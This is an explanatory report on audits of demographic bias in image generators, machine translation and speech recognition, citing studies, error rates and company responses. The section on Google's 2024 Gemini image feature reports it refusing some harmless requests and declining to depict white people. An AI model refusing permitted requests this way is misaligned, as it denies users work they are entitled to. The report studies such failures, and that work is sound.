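An audit that uses only neutral prompts can also miss skews that appear when a user specifies an emotion. Averaged across the eight models, the share of white faces rose from 49.0% under the neutral prompt to 81.4% when the prompt asked for a disgusted person. Asking for an angry person cut the share of people aged 20 to 39 from 80.3% to 40.4%.

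Wei and colleagues also counted intersectional subgroups. Black women under 40 made up 1.3% of the faces from neutral prompts, but they estimate that the group is about 5.3% of the world's population. Four of the models produced none, which is unsurprising because under 1% of their faces were Black. Stable Diffusion 3.5 gives better evidence of a problem that separate counts of race and gender would miss. Of its 1,000 faces, 13.9% were Black, 17.2% were women and nearly all were young. If those traits were independent, about 23 faces would have been young Black women, but only 6 were. They make a similar point about FLUX, but its shortfall, 19 faces instead of about 25, could easily be chance.

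### Proxies from US discrimination law

US courts and agencies often accept indirect evidence of racial discrimination, such as an employer's treatment of people with "ethnic" names or a lender's refusal to issue mortgages in certain neighbourhoods. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, adapted this idea to image generators. Their prompts ask for a person with a particular occupation, home town or surname, and never mention race. The US census gives the racial makeup of each group, so every prompt has its own reference distribution.

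The prompts covered 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, and three models each generated 100 images per prompt. The average total variation distance from the census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Even a generator that matched the census exactly would score roughly 0.05, because the mix in any 100 images varies by chance. The classifier labelled the person Black in only 172 of Imagen's 15,000 images. Imagen's share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where the real group was more than 5% Black.

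Distance from the census does not measure how varied the images are. Stable Diffusion was the furthest from the census but produced the widest range of skin tones. In all three models, the images of people labelled Black were more alike than those within other racial groups, which suggests that the models show Black people with less variety.

Mucher and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier and compared its labels with those of two human raters on 300 images. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.79 between the two raters and averaged 0.72 between them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category it was only 0.46, partly because Gemini tended to choose that label for faces the raters saw as white, so the results for Hispanic people are unreliable. The average distances also depend on the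 prompts, for which the researchers picked occupations, places and surnames common in each racial group.

The method also responds to a legal problem. The US Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body that required AI companies to meet demographic targets might be compelling speech. They think measuring and disclosing the gap is legally safer, because it doesn't require a company to say what mix would be fair.

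### Which distribution should the images match?

The choice of reference can reverse an audit's conclusion. Mucher and colleagues note that 5% of US lawyers are Black. If 10% of the lawyers in a generator's pictures were Black, Black lawyers would be overrepresented compared with the profession, but underrepresented compared with the US population (about 14% Black) or an equal split between four racial groups (25% each).

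Matching the occupation's demographics makes sense for a picture meant to show today's workforce. The main objection is that it also reproduces the effects of past exclusion, and Mucher and colleagues warn that even accurate proportions can reinforce stereotypes. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing a less inclusive set of AI-generated faces increased people's racial and gender biases, while a more inclusive set could reduce them. The experiment supports showing more variety than the occupation has, but it doesn't establish how much more.

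Matching the population avoids treating the current workforce as the standard, but it requires choosing a population. About 90% of the faces from Hunyuan, a Chinese model, were Asian, which is far from the world's makeup but close to China's. Some Western models that overrepresent white people relative to the world look much less skewed when compared with the US and Europe. All eight models overrepresented young adults relative to both global and regional figures, so that finding depends less on the choice of population.

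An equal split is the most common definition of fairness in research on image generators, according to Teo and colleagues. It requires no census data and is simple to apply to gender if the auditor uses two categories. For race, the target depends on how many categories the auditor uses. With four, each should get 25% of the images, and with seven, each should get about 14%.

The user's request should take priority when it specifies who should be in the picture. If someone asks for a Black teacher, a picture of a white teacher is wrong, so an auditor can measure accuracy. But this leaves open who should appear when the user just asks for a teacher.

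Which of these references is right depends on what the pictures are for, so an audit cannot settle it. Auditors can instead publish the shares for each prompt and let readers compare them with whichever reference they prefer. Some results would be hard to defend under any of these references. If DeepFace's labels are roughly right, a service that shows no Black people in 1,600 pictures of "a person" does not match the world's population, the US population or an equal split.

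### Gemini's inaccurate historical scenes

In February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity.

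But the feature also added demographic variety where this made the picture inaccurate. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that it put women or people of colour into pictures of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and sometimes declined to depict white people. Google suspended the generation of images of people about three weeks after launch.

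Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the company's testing more directly, saying that the mistake was "mostly due to not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*).

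Neither Raghavan nor Brin said which prompts Google had tried before launch. An audit that used only neutral prompts could have missed both faults, and might have scored the feature well for showing a mix of people. Prompts that described a historical scene or named a group would have been more likely to expose the faults. They are also easier to score, because a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, has a clear right answer.

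Albergotti argues that the fault lay in the software guardrails Google had put on top of the model. If so, an auditor who tests a model through an API may get different results than app users do, because the API and the app can have different guardrails. Balestri's 2026 audit used an API, so its finding that about 96% of the people Gemini generated were white may not hold for the Gemini app.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming" (having people deliberately try to make a system fail). In early March, Brin said Gemini was at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered. That figure doesn't show how Gemini handled cases outside the test set, where the original problem may have been.

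Google announced in late August 2024 that Gemini would resume generating images of people, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Quartz reports that Google had made technical changes, improved its evaluation sets, done red-teaming and written clear product principles. Paying users who wrote in English got access first.

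## Machine translation and the gender it chooses

Translation services often have to choose a gender that the source text doesn't specify. English "the doctor" can mean a man or a woman, but Spanish needs either "el doctor" or "la doctora". Translating into English can require the same choice. Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for both "he" and "she", so "o bir doktor" could mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor".

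A translation service learns from millions of existing translations and tends to produce the wording they make most likely. If most doctors in those translations are men, it will tend to use the masculine for doctors. Johnson (2018), a Google engineer, acknowledged in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* that the service had historically made doctors male and nurses female when translating from Turkish.

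Translating "The doctor finished her shift" into Spanish with "el doctor" is an error, because "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. When a sentence leaves the gender open, bias shows up only as a pattern across many translations. *Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about six people entering a bar. Google Translate's Greek version made the doctor, the chief executive and the plumber masculine, and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner feminine. None of these choices is wrong on its own, but together they follow gender stereotypes.

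### Google Translate and the US workforce

For *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) took 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They put each into a short sentence meaning, for example, "he or she is an engineer" in 12 languages that can leave the person's gender open, including Hungarian, Turkish and Chinese. They then translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

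The translations used "he" 58.9% of the time, "she" 11.8% and a gender-neutral pronoun 15.9%. The counting program found no pronoun in the rest. Prates and colleagues didn't expect an even split, but argued that a translation tool should not understate women's presence in a job. Across the same occupations, women held an average of 35.9% of the jobs. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because neutral translations count as "not she". Among translations that used "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", still less than half of women's share of the jobs.

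| Job category | Women in US jobs | Translated as "she" | Translated as "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | 87.1% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education, training and library | 73.0% | 23.5% | 53.0% |
| Office and administrative support | 72.2% | 11.0% | 58.8% |
| Life, physical and social science | 47.4% | 5.9% | 73.3% |
| Computer and mathematical | 25.5% | 4.2% | 66.1% |
| Construction and extraction | 3.0% | 8.6% | 61.9% |

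The service used "he" more often than "she" even for healthcare support jobs, where nearly nine in ten workers were women. Prates and colleagues report no correlation between the share of women in a job and the share of feminine translations, but their figures for 22 job categories suggest a correlation of about 0.75. The translations apparently did reflect differences between jobs, but they were strongly skewed toward "he" overall.

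The average also hides large differences between source languages. In translations from Finnish and Hungarian, "she" made up 37 to 38% of the gendered pronouns, close to the US employment figure. In translations from Malay it made up 4%, and from Japanese almost none. Even a total that matches the workforce can consist of stereotypes, for example if every engineer is "he" and every nurse is "she". Showing only one translation encourages this, because a service that always picks the likelier pronoun will write "he" every time for an occupation in which 60% of the people are men.

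US employment figures are also an odd standard for judging translations from Hungarian. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) compared Google's translations from Hungarian with job statistics for the source and target countries, and with a survey of which jobs Hungarians see as masculine or feminine. It found bias against both genders, though much more often against women. The translations were closer to people's perceptions than to the statistics.

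As with generated pictures, the choice of reference changes the size of the bias. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues measure it as

(p − r) / r

where p is the share of masculine translations and r is the share in the reference. Suppose a service makes "the lawyer" masculine 90% of the time. Against an even split the score is 0.8, meaning 80% more masculine translations than expected. If 75% of lawyers are men, the score against the workforce is only 0.2.

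### Google shows both versions

In December 2018, three months after Prates and colleagues posted their paper, Google began to show a feminine and a masculine translation side by side. Google cited no study in its announcement, so it's unclear whether the paper influenced the decision. The feature covered single English words translated into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences translated from Turkish into English.

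For Turkish sentences, Johnson describes three steps. A classifier first detected whether the sentence left the person's gender open. The translation model then produced a feminine and a masculine version, each prompted by a marker at the start of the sentence. Finally, the system checked that the two versions had the right genders and differed in nothing else. If one version had "really" where the other had "actually", the user saw only the default translation. Because the check was so strict, users got both versions for only about 60% of eligible queries.

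Google replaced this method in 2020. *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes the new system, which translates the sentence once, checks whether the translation has added a gender that the original lacks, and if so rewrites it in the other gender. This made the feature easier to extend, and Google added translation from English to Spanish and from Finnish, Hungarian and Persian to English. Google measures bias as the share of translations that pick a gender the source doesn't specify, so a fall from 90% to 45% would count as a 50% reduction. By this measure, the new system cut bias by at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian, and by 95% for Turkish.

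Showing both versions of an ambiguous sentence works well because the user can pick the right one, but it is practical only for short texts. According to a Google help page, as of June 2026 Google offered both versions of single words in several languages, and of short phrases and sentences in fewer. Longer texts are harder because each person of unknown gender doubles the number of possible translations, so the sentence about six people in a bar would need 64. The feature also doesn't help when a sentence already states someone's gender, since the service must then translate the gender correctly.

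### WinoMT, step by step

The standard test for sentences that state the gender is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. It has 3,888 English sentences, each with a person whose job title the test scores. In 1,826 of them a pronoun shows that this person is a man, in 1,822 a woman, and in 240 the pronoun is neutral. About half of the gendered sentences follow a job stereotype and half go against it. One sentence goes through the test like this:

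1. **Build the sentence.** "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation." The word "her" refers to the doctor, so the label is "doctor, female". This goes against the stereotype. The nurse's gender is open.
2. **Translate it.** The service returns a Spanish sentence with "el doctor" and "la enfermera".
3. **Align the words.** A program matches each English word to its translation and pairs "the doctor" with "el doctor".
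4. **Read the gender.** A second program analyses the form of the Spanish words and finds that "el doctor" is masculine.
5. **Score it.** The label is female, so the translation is wrong. "La doctora" would have been right. The test ignores "la enfermera", because the English doesn't give the nurse's gender.

Accuracy is the share of all sentences in which the translation gives the scored person the right gender. The stereotype gap is the difference in performance between sentences that follow the stereotype and sentences that go against it. A service that gets 70% of the first group right and 45% of the second has a gap of 25 points. The table gives the 2019 results for four commercial services, with accuracy first and the stereotype gap second.

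| Into | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% / 21.3 | 47.3% / 23.2 | 59.4% / 22.3 | 45.6% / 15.0 |
| French | 63.6% / 26.7 | 44.7% / 29.7 | 55.2% / 24.9 | 45.0% / 9.4 |
| Italian | 39.6% / 21.5 | 39.8% / 17.0 | 42.4% / 18.5 | 38.9% / 9.4 |
| Russian | 37.7% / 11.4 | 36.8% / 8.5 | 39.7% / 9.2 | 37.3% / 9.3 |
| Ukrainian | 38.4% / 10.8 | 41.3% / 11.8 | Not offered | 28.9% / 12.9 |
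| Hebrew | 53.7% / 37.8 | 48.1% / 32.9 | 50.5% / 47.3 | 46.6% / 24.5 |
| Arabic | 48.5% / 16.1 | 47.3% / 13.4 | 49.8% / 19.0 | 47.0% / 5.3 |
| German | 59.4% / 12.5 | 74.1% / 30.2 | 62.4% / 16.7 | 48.6% / 10.3 |

A service that ignored the pronouns and translated everyone as masculine would score 47%, because that is the share of sentences about men. Most scores were near or below that. The very low ones, such as those for Russian, probably include many words whose gender the program couldn't identify, which count as errors.

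Every service did better on stereotypical roles in every language. But a service can have a small stereotype gap and still be biased. One that made everyone masculine would have almost no gap, because it would get men right and women wrong whatever their jobs. SYSTRAN's Arabic translations had the smallest gap, 5.3 points, and were 47.0% accurate.

Stanovsky and colleagues also showed that gender-stereotyped adjectives could offset stereotypes about jobs. They added "pretty" before each woman's job title and "handsome" before each man's. Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian, although the pronoun already indicated the person's gender. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google translated "she" correctly but used the masculine "el panadero" for the baker. When "pretty" was added before "baker",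 Google used the feminine "la panadera".

The automatic scoring is fairly reliable. Native speakers agreed with the program on 87% of a sample of translations, and with each other on 90%. The bigger weakness is that researchers wrote the test sentences to a formula, and people seldom write like that. Some words also have no feminine form, such as "sastre", the Spanish for tailor. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites a count in which 381 of 394 Icelandic occupation terms were grammatically masculine, and these nouns are correct for women too.

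### Sentences from real talks

Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli (2023), in *Good, but not always Fair*, tested Google Translate, DeepL and ModernMT on about 1,000 passages per language from TED talks rather than on formulaic sentences. They collected the Spanish, French and Italian translations in November 2022. Annotators had marked every gendered word in the talks' human translations and added its form in the other gender, so a program could check which form each service used. The program could not score a word if the service had phrased the passage differently from the human translation, which ruled out 20 to 31% of the marked words.

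The results depended heavily on whether the passage gave the person's gender. When it did, accuracy on masculine and feminine forms differed by at most about 12 points, and DeepL did equally well on both in Spanish. When a speaker gave no indication, as in "As a scientist, I…", the services usually used masculine forms. In the Italian set, Google used the feminine for only 9.2% of the words women had spoken about themselves. DeepL did best, but used it for only 20 to 37% across the three languages.

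No service could have known from the text that the scientist was a woman, so these are a different kind of error from a mistranslated "she", but they are still wrong for the woman who wanted her talk translated. The test also shows that the service with better overall quality isn't always more accurate on gender, since Google scored higher than DeepL on quality in Spanish and French but lower on gender accuracy.

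### From German and into Portuguese

German job titles often show the person's gender, which should make the task easier. Kappl (2025) wrote a 288-sentence German version of WinoMT for *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* and used it to test five translation services and a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Google still translated "die Managerin" (a female manager) as "el gerente" (a male manager).

One possible reason is that Google often translated between other languages through English, as Prates and colleagues noted in 2018. "Die Managerin" would become "the manager" and lose its gender before it was translated into Spanish. Kappl didn't test this explanation and blames the models and their training data.

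GPT-4o-mini had the highest accuracy in all seven target languages, from 55.4% in Russian to 95.8% in Spanish. Google ranged from 42.7% to 66.8%. GPT-4o-mini's stereotype gap was under 6 points everywhere except Russian, where it did 15.5 points better on roles that went against the stereotype. Amazon had the largest gap, 24.5 points in French. Kappl describes this as a bias towards non-stereotypical roles, but by the paper's own formula it is a bias towards stereotypical ones. The true accuracies may be higher, because the alignment program often failed on German sentences and Kappl counted those cases as wrong.

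The language models had no such advantage in a study of translation from English into European Portuguese. Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, drew 120 sentences from WinoMT that all went against a stereotype, half about men and half about women, and checked the translations by hand. The paper doesn't give accuracy separately for men and women, so the table's figures for each are estimates from its totals.

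| Service | Right gender for the job title | For men (estimate) | For women (estimate) | Right pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 67.5% | 85% | 50% | 54.2% |
| DeepL | 58.3% | 79% | 38% | 54.2% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 55.0% | 52% | 58% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.7% | 77% | 27% | 96.7% |

DeepSeek-V3 translated 96.7% of the pronouns correctly but gave only about a quarter of the women a feminine job title, an error similar to the one Google made with the baker in 2019. Google and DeepL had few wrong pronouns. They scored lower on pronouns mainly because some of their Portuguese sentences didn't show the pronoun's gender, which the grammar often allows.

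The sentences also mentioned a second person whose gender was not stated. Google followed the stereotype for 88.3% of these people and DeepSeek-V3 for 72.5%, and the other two systems fell in between. The translation services were better at following a stated gender, while the language models followed stereotypes somewhat less often when no gender was stated.

Some of the supposed errors may be legitimate readings. In "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", Xu and Mendes take "she" to be the mechanic, but the mechanic could equally be congratulating the clerk on winning. Their sample is also small, with only 60 sentences about women.

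### What has improved since 2019

None of these later audits repeated the 2019 test with the same languages, so they give only indirect evidence of progress. Google's 67.5% in Portuguese is encouraging because in 2019 it scored 53.1% in Spanish, a closely related language, on a set in which about half of the gendered sentences followed the stereotype and were easier. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since Xu and Mendes read the translations themselves and had no unreadable words to count as errors.

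There is less sign of progress on ambiguous sentences. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tested DeepL, Google and GPT-4o in February and March 2025 on 480 sentences such as "The assistant finished the work". DeepL made the person masculine 70% of the time, Google 71% and GPT-4o 77%, averaged over Greek, German and Spanish. Adding an adjective that people associate with women, such as "shy", made a masculine translation less likely, but mainly for jobs that women dominate. The systems made people in other jobs masculine about nine times out of ten.

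Dutch was the exception. Its translations were mostly neutral because most Dutch job titles have no separate feminine form in common use. A service's results in one language therefore don't reliably predict its results in another.

A language model can offer alternatives if the user asks. Hackenbuchner and colleagues got more varied and more neutral translations from GPT-4o by asking for every possible gender. EuroLLM, a smaller open model, mostly failed to respond usefully to the same request. But users have to know about the problem before they can ask. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger models, so these results may not apply to the models people use now.

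### The cost of correcting feminine translations

Accuracy scores don't measure how much the errors burden people. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured this by having 88 people correct Google's translations from English. Most were professional translators and 14 were high-school students. For each set of 250 sentences, some participants made the references to people feminine and others made the same references masculine. Nobody edited the same sentence twice. The editing software recorded how long participants took and what they changed.

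| Sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences edited, feminine | Sentences edited, masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, gender stated in the English | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 | 83 |
| Italian, TED talks, gender open | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, biographies, gender open | 2 h 38 min | 57 min | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, biographies, gender open | 2 h 13 min | 1 h 13 min | 242 | 93 |
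| German, biographies, gender open | 2 h 12 min | 30 min | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, biographies, edited by students | 2 h 8 min | 29 min | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took just over twice as long and needed about three times as many edits. The first row is the most damaging for Google, because the feminine versions took 36% longer even though the English stated the person's gender. The students' results isolate the effect of gender most clearly, because the students changed little except the gendered words.

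Savoldi and colleagues priced the professionals' corrections of the three Italian sets at typical market rates. If the price depends on the amount of editing, the customer pays €202.63 for the feminine version and €177.30 for the masculine one. If it depends only on the number of words, both versions cost €177.30 and the translator does the extra work unpaid. The 14% price difference understates the extra work, because the rate rises in steps and the feminine version was only one step higher, despite having more than twice the edit rate.

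Every sentence in the study referred to a person in a way that needed a gender. The results therefore apply to a CV or a biography, and a typical page of text would show a smaller difference. The editors were also told which gender to use. A user who doesn't read the target language well might miss the mistake and send out a CV that describes her as a man.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to the extra time and edits needed to correct gender. The most common one, BLEU, counts how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference. To measure bias, researchers compare the service's output with a feminine and a masculine reference and subtract one score from the other. Savoldi and colleagues found that this difference correlated only weakly with the extra time or edits. In the Italian biographies, about 2.4 words in a sentence of 17 carried the person's gender, so most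 of what BLEU compares is the same in both references. BLEU also doesn't measure the time someone spends finding and checking a wrong ending. COMET, a newer metric that usually agrees better with human judgments of quality, correlated very weakly too.

Some automatic scores of translation quality may favour masculine forms. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* describes a 2025 test in which scoring programs tended to rate the masculine version higher when two translations differed only in grammatical gender. It argues that this isn't always bias, because in Icelandic the masculine is often the only correct form. But in a language where both forms are ordinary, a developer who used such a score to choose between models could end up with more masculine translations without noticing.

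### Non-binary people and race

Most of these tests cover only men and women. Kappl's German sentences have no neutral pronouns or job titles. Google said in its 2018 announcement that it was thinking about non-binary gender but had left it out of the launch.

Translation services seem to seldom keep gender neutral. Hackenbuchner and colleagues tested 30 sentences, such as "The assistant finished their work", for which they accepted only a neutral translation. Google produced one in German and none in Greek, Spanish or Dutch. GPT-4o produced none in German, Greek or Spanish, but 70% of its Dutch translations were neutral. *FairTranslate* (2025), an English–French test set, includes an inclusive form as well as feminine and masculine ones. On ambiguous sentences, a small open model, Gemma2-2B, scored 85.8 on the COMET quality metric for the inclusive form and 89.4 for the masculine.

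Researchers disagree on whether a service should use gender-neutral wording whenever it can. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues accept either gender in an ambiguous sentence, partly because neutral wording can be awkward or impossible in Greek and French. *Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) labels a translation "wrongly gendered" if it uses a masculine or feminine form without a cue in the English. The same Greek translation could therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

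None of these audits tested race. Gender is easy to audit because grammar requires the service to choose a form that a program can detect, but few languages require a similar choice for race. Racial bias would more likely appear as unequal accuracy. The language identification program langid.py, for example, more often failed to recognise African-American English as English, and a translation service might mistranslate the same messages. An auditor could write each test message in both African-American and standard American English, have both versions translated, and ask bilingual speakers to count the errors.

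## Speech recognition for Black and white speakers

The best-known audit of speech recognition by race, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Newer systems make fewer errors, but those tested by race still do worse for Black speakers. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare Black and white speakers on the current versions of those five services.

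### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a tester compares it with one typed by a person and counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (words nobody said). The word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "she is going to the store today" and the service writes "she going to a store today now". It has left out "is", written "a" for "the" and added "now", so the rate is 3/7, or 43%. Insertions can push the rate above 100%.

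Word error rate counts every word equally, although some words matter more than others. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) found that errors often fell on names and pronouns, which could have serious consequences in a police investigation.

The error rate also depends on how the tester cleans up the transcripts. If the human transcript includes "um" and the service leaves it out, that counts as a deletion error unless the tester removes such words from both transcripts. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from six services in October 2023. Most of the services removed these words automatically, but Amazon's did not.

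### Interviews with 115 people

Koenecke and colleagues used interviews that linguists had recorded to study how people talk. The 73 Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, North Carolina, a rural and almost entirely Black community. They spoke African-American English to varying degrees. The 42 white speakers came from Sacramento and Humboldt County in California.

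The researchers extracted snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They chose 2,141 snippets from each group so that the two sets had similar mixes of age, gender and length, 19.8 hours in all. They standardised spellings, for example changing "aks" to "ask" in the human transcripts, so that the usual spelling in a service's transcript didn't count as an error.

All five services made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, 45% and 23%. Averaged over the services, the rate was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women, so the racial gap was wider among men. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is unusable, the services produced unusable transcripts for 23% of the Black speakers' snippets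 and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

The published standard errors, about 0.4 points or less for each racial average, are probably too small because each person supplied dozens of snippets. Chance is still very unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

### Sound, vocabulary and grammar

Speech recognition systems of that period generally combined an acoustic model, which identifies the speaker's sounds, with a language model, which predicts likely sequences of words. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which caused the gap.

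The researchers first checked whether missing vocabulary caused the gap. They listed every word each service had produced in any transcript. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers used and 98.6% of the words white speakers used. The other services' lists gave similar results, so missing words could not explain the gap.

Grammar was harder to check because the companies don't publish their language models. The researchers used three public ones instead, including GPT-2, and measured perplexity:

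perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each word, given the words before it)

GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers'. Lower perplexity means the text is easier to predict, and a model that gave every word a 1 in 50 chance would have a perplexity of 50. Dialect grammar made some sentences harder to predict, since "he a pastor" scored 305 and "he's a pastor" scored 67. But the Black speakers used fewer different words overall, which makes text more predictable.

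The most direct test compared 206 matched phrases of five to eight words, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said.

| Service | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

When speakers say the same words, the average error rate is about 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers, a ratio close to that in the full test. Vocabulary and grammar can't cause this gap because the words are identical. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were mainly responsible, probably because the companies had trained them on too little audio from Black speakers. This inference is reasonable, but they did not see the training data.

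The comparison of identical phrases also can't rule out grammar as a cause of errors. It included only phrases that both Black and white speakers had said, which excludes most distinctively African-American grammar. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) cites research that found higher error rates around the habitual "be", as in "she be working" (she usually works). It also describes how pronunciation can cause errors when speakers drop the last consonant of a word, so that "cold" sounds like "coal".

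### Region, recording quality and everyday use

All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived in the East, so regional accents could explain part of the gap. The Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* describes a 2025 study in which a speech recognition system misidentified more vowels from speakers in eastern Tennessee than from speakers in central Pennsylvania.

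Recording quality is another possible cause. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while all the others were digital and more recent. Human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the Black speakers' snippets and 11% of the white speakers', but removing snippets with questionable content barely changed the results.

The Washington and Rochester interviews are easier to compare because linguists recorded both sets digitally in 2016. The median error rate was 31% in Washington but 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18%. A linguist who coded a sample of the snippets counted about one feature of African-American English for every 11 words in Washington and one for every 21 in Rochester. This suggests that dialect rather than race itself caused many of the errors. It also means that the 35% average doesn't apply to all Black Americans, many of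 whom use few of these features. However, only 13 speakers came from Rochester, so the difference between the cities could partly reflect who happened to take part.

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the regional problem by testing only people who lived in the Pacific Northwest. They ran the services in 2022, three years before the paper came out. Speakers read words in the sentence "write ___ today".

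| Service | Error rate, African American speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% |
| Google | 26% | 16% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% |
| Average | 20% | 15% |

A gap within one region supports dialect as a cause, but there were only four speakers in each group, and IBM's service showed no gap. Scott and colleagues blame differences in vowels, such as a distinction between "caught" and "cot" that many Americans no longer make. Their counts give this explanation limited support, because the two vowel features they emphasise coincided with only 10 of the 1,854 errors that Apple's service made for African American speakers.

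Long interviews also differ from everyday commands and dictation. People talk more casually to an interviewer, which probably raises error rates. But people whose speech a system often gets wrong may slow down or change their accent when using it, according to *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023). A test on recorded commands could then show a small gap because users had already made the effort to adapt. The interviews are better evidence for services that transcribe meetings, job interviews or court hearings, where people aren't adjusting their speech for a machine.

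### What companies did next

A follow-up study by researchers at Stanford and Google, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), found that recognition errors made African American users feel "othered". Google Research also worked with Howard University, a historically Black university, to increase the representation of Black American dialects in AI (The Dig, *Howard University and Google Research Enhance A.I. Speech Recognition*).

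More training audio seems to help. In the 2023 paper on audio classification, researchers used a program to pick out recordings of African-American English and trained a speech recogniser further on them. This cut the relative gap between that dialect and mainstream American English by 38.9%, but cut the error rate for African-American English by only 7.7%, which would lower a 35% error rate to about 32%.

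*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared corporate disclosures with a database of AI incidents and found that none of the five companies had disclosed the risk of racial disparities in speech recognition before or after the 2020 study.

### Newer models, tested by race

The most useful recent comparison is *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine models that anyone can download, including three versions of OpenAI's widely used Whisper and five models that pass the audio to a large language model, which writes the transcript. The test used about 26,000 recordings of people in the US reading the same set of sentences. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error rates.

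| Model | White speakers | Black speakers | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large (no language model) | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Whisper medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | 3.0% | 11.0% | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 |
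| Granite-Speech 2B | 10.0% | 13.4% | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Granite-Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of seven ethnic groups on every model. The relative gap between Black and white speakers was wider on most of the models built on large language models than on Whisper. Training data could also explain this, because the developers used different recordings. Ginjala and colleagues concluded that language models trained mostly on standard written English do not make the disparity worse, but they divided the highest error rate of any group by the lowest, which for Whisper was that of Asian speakers.

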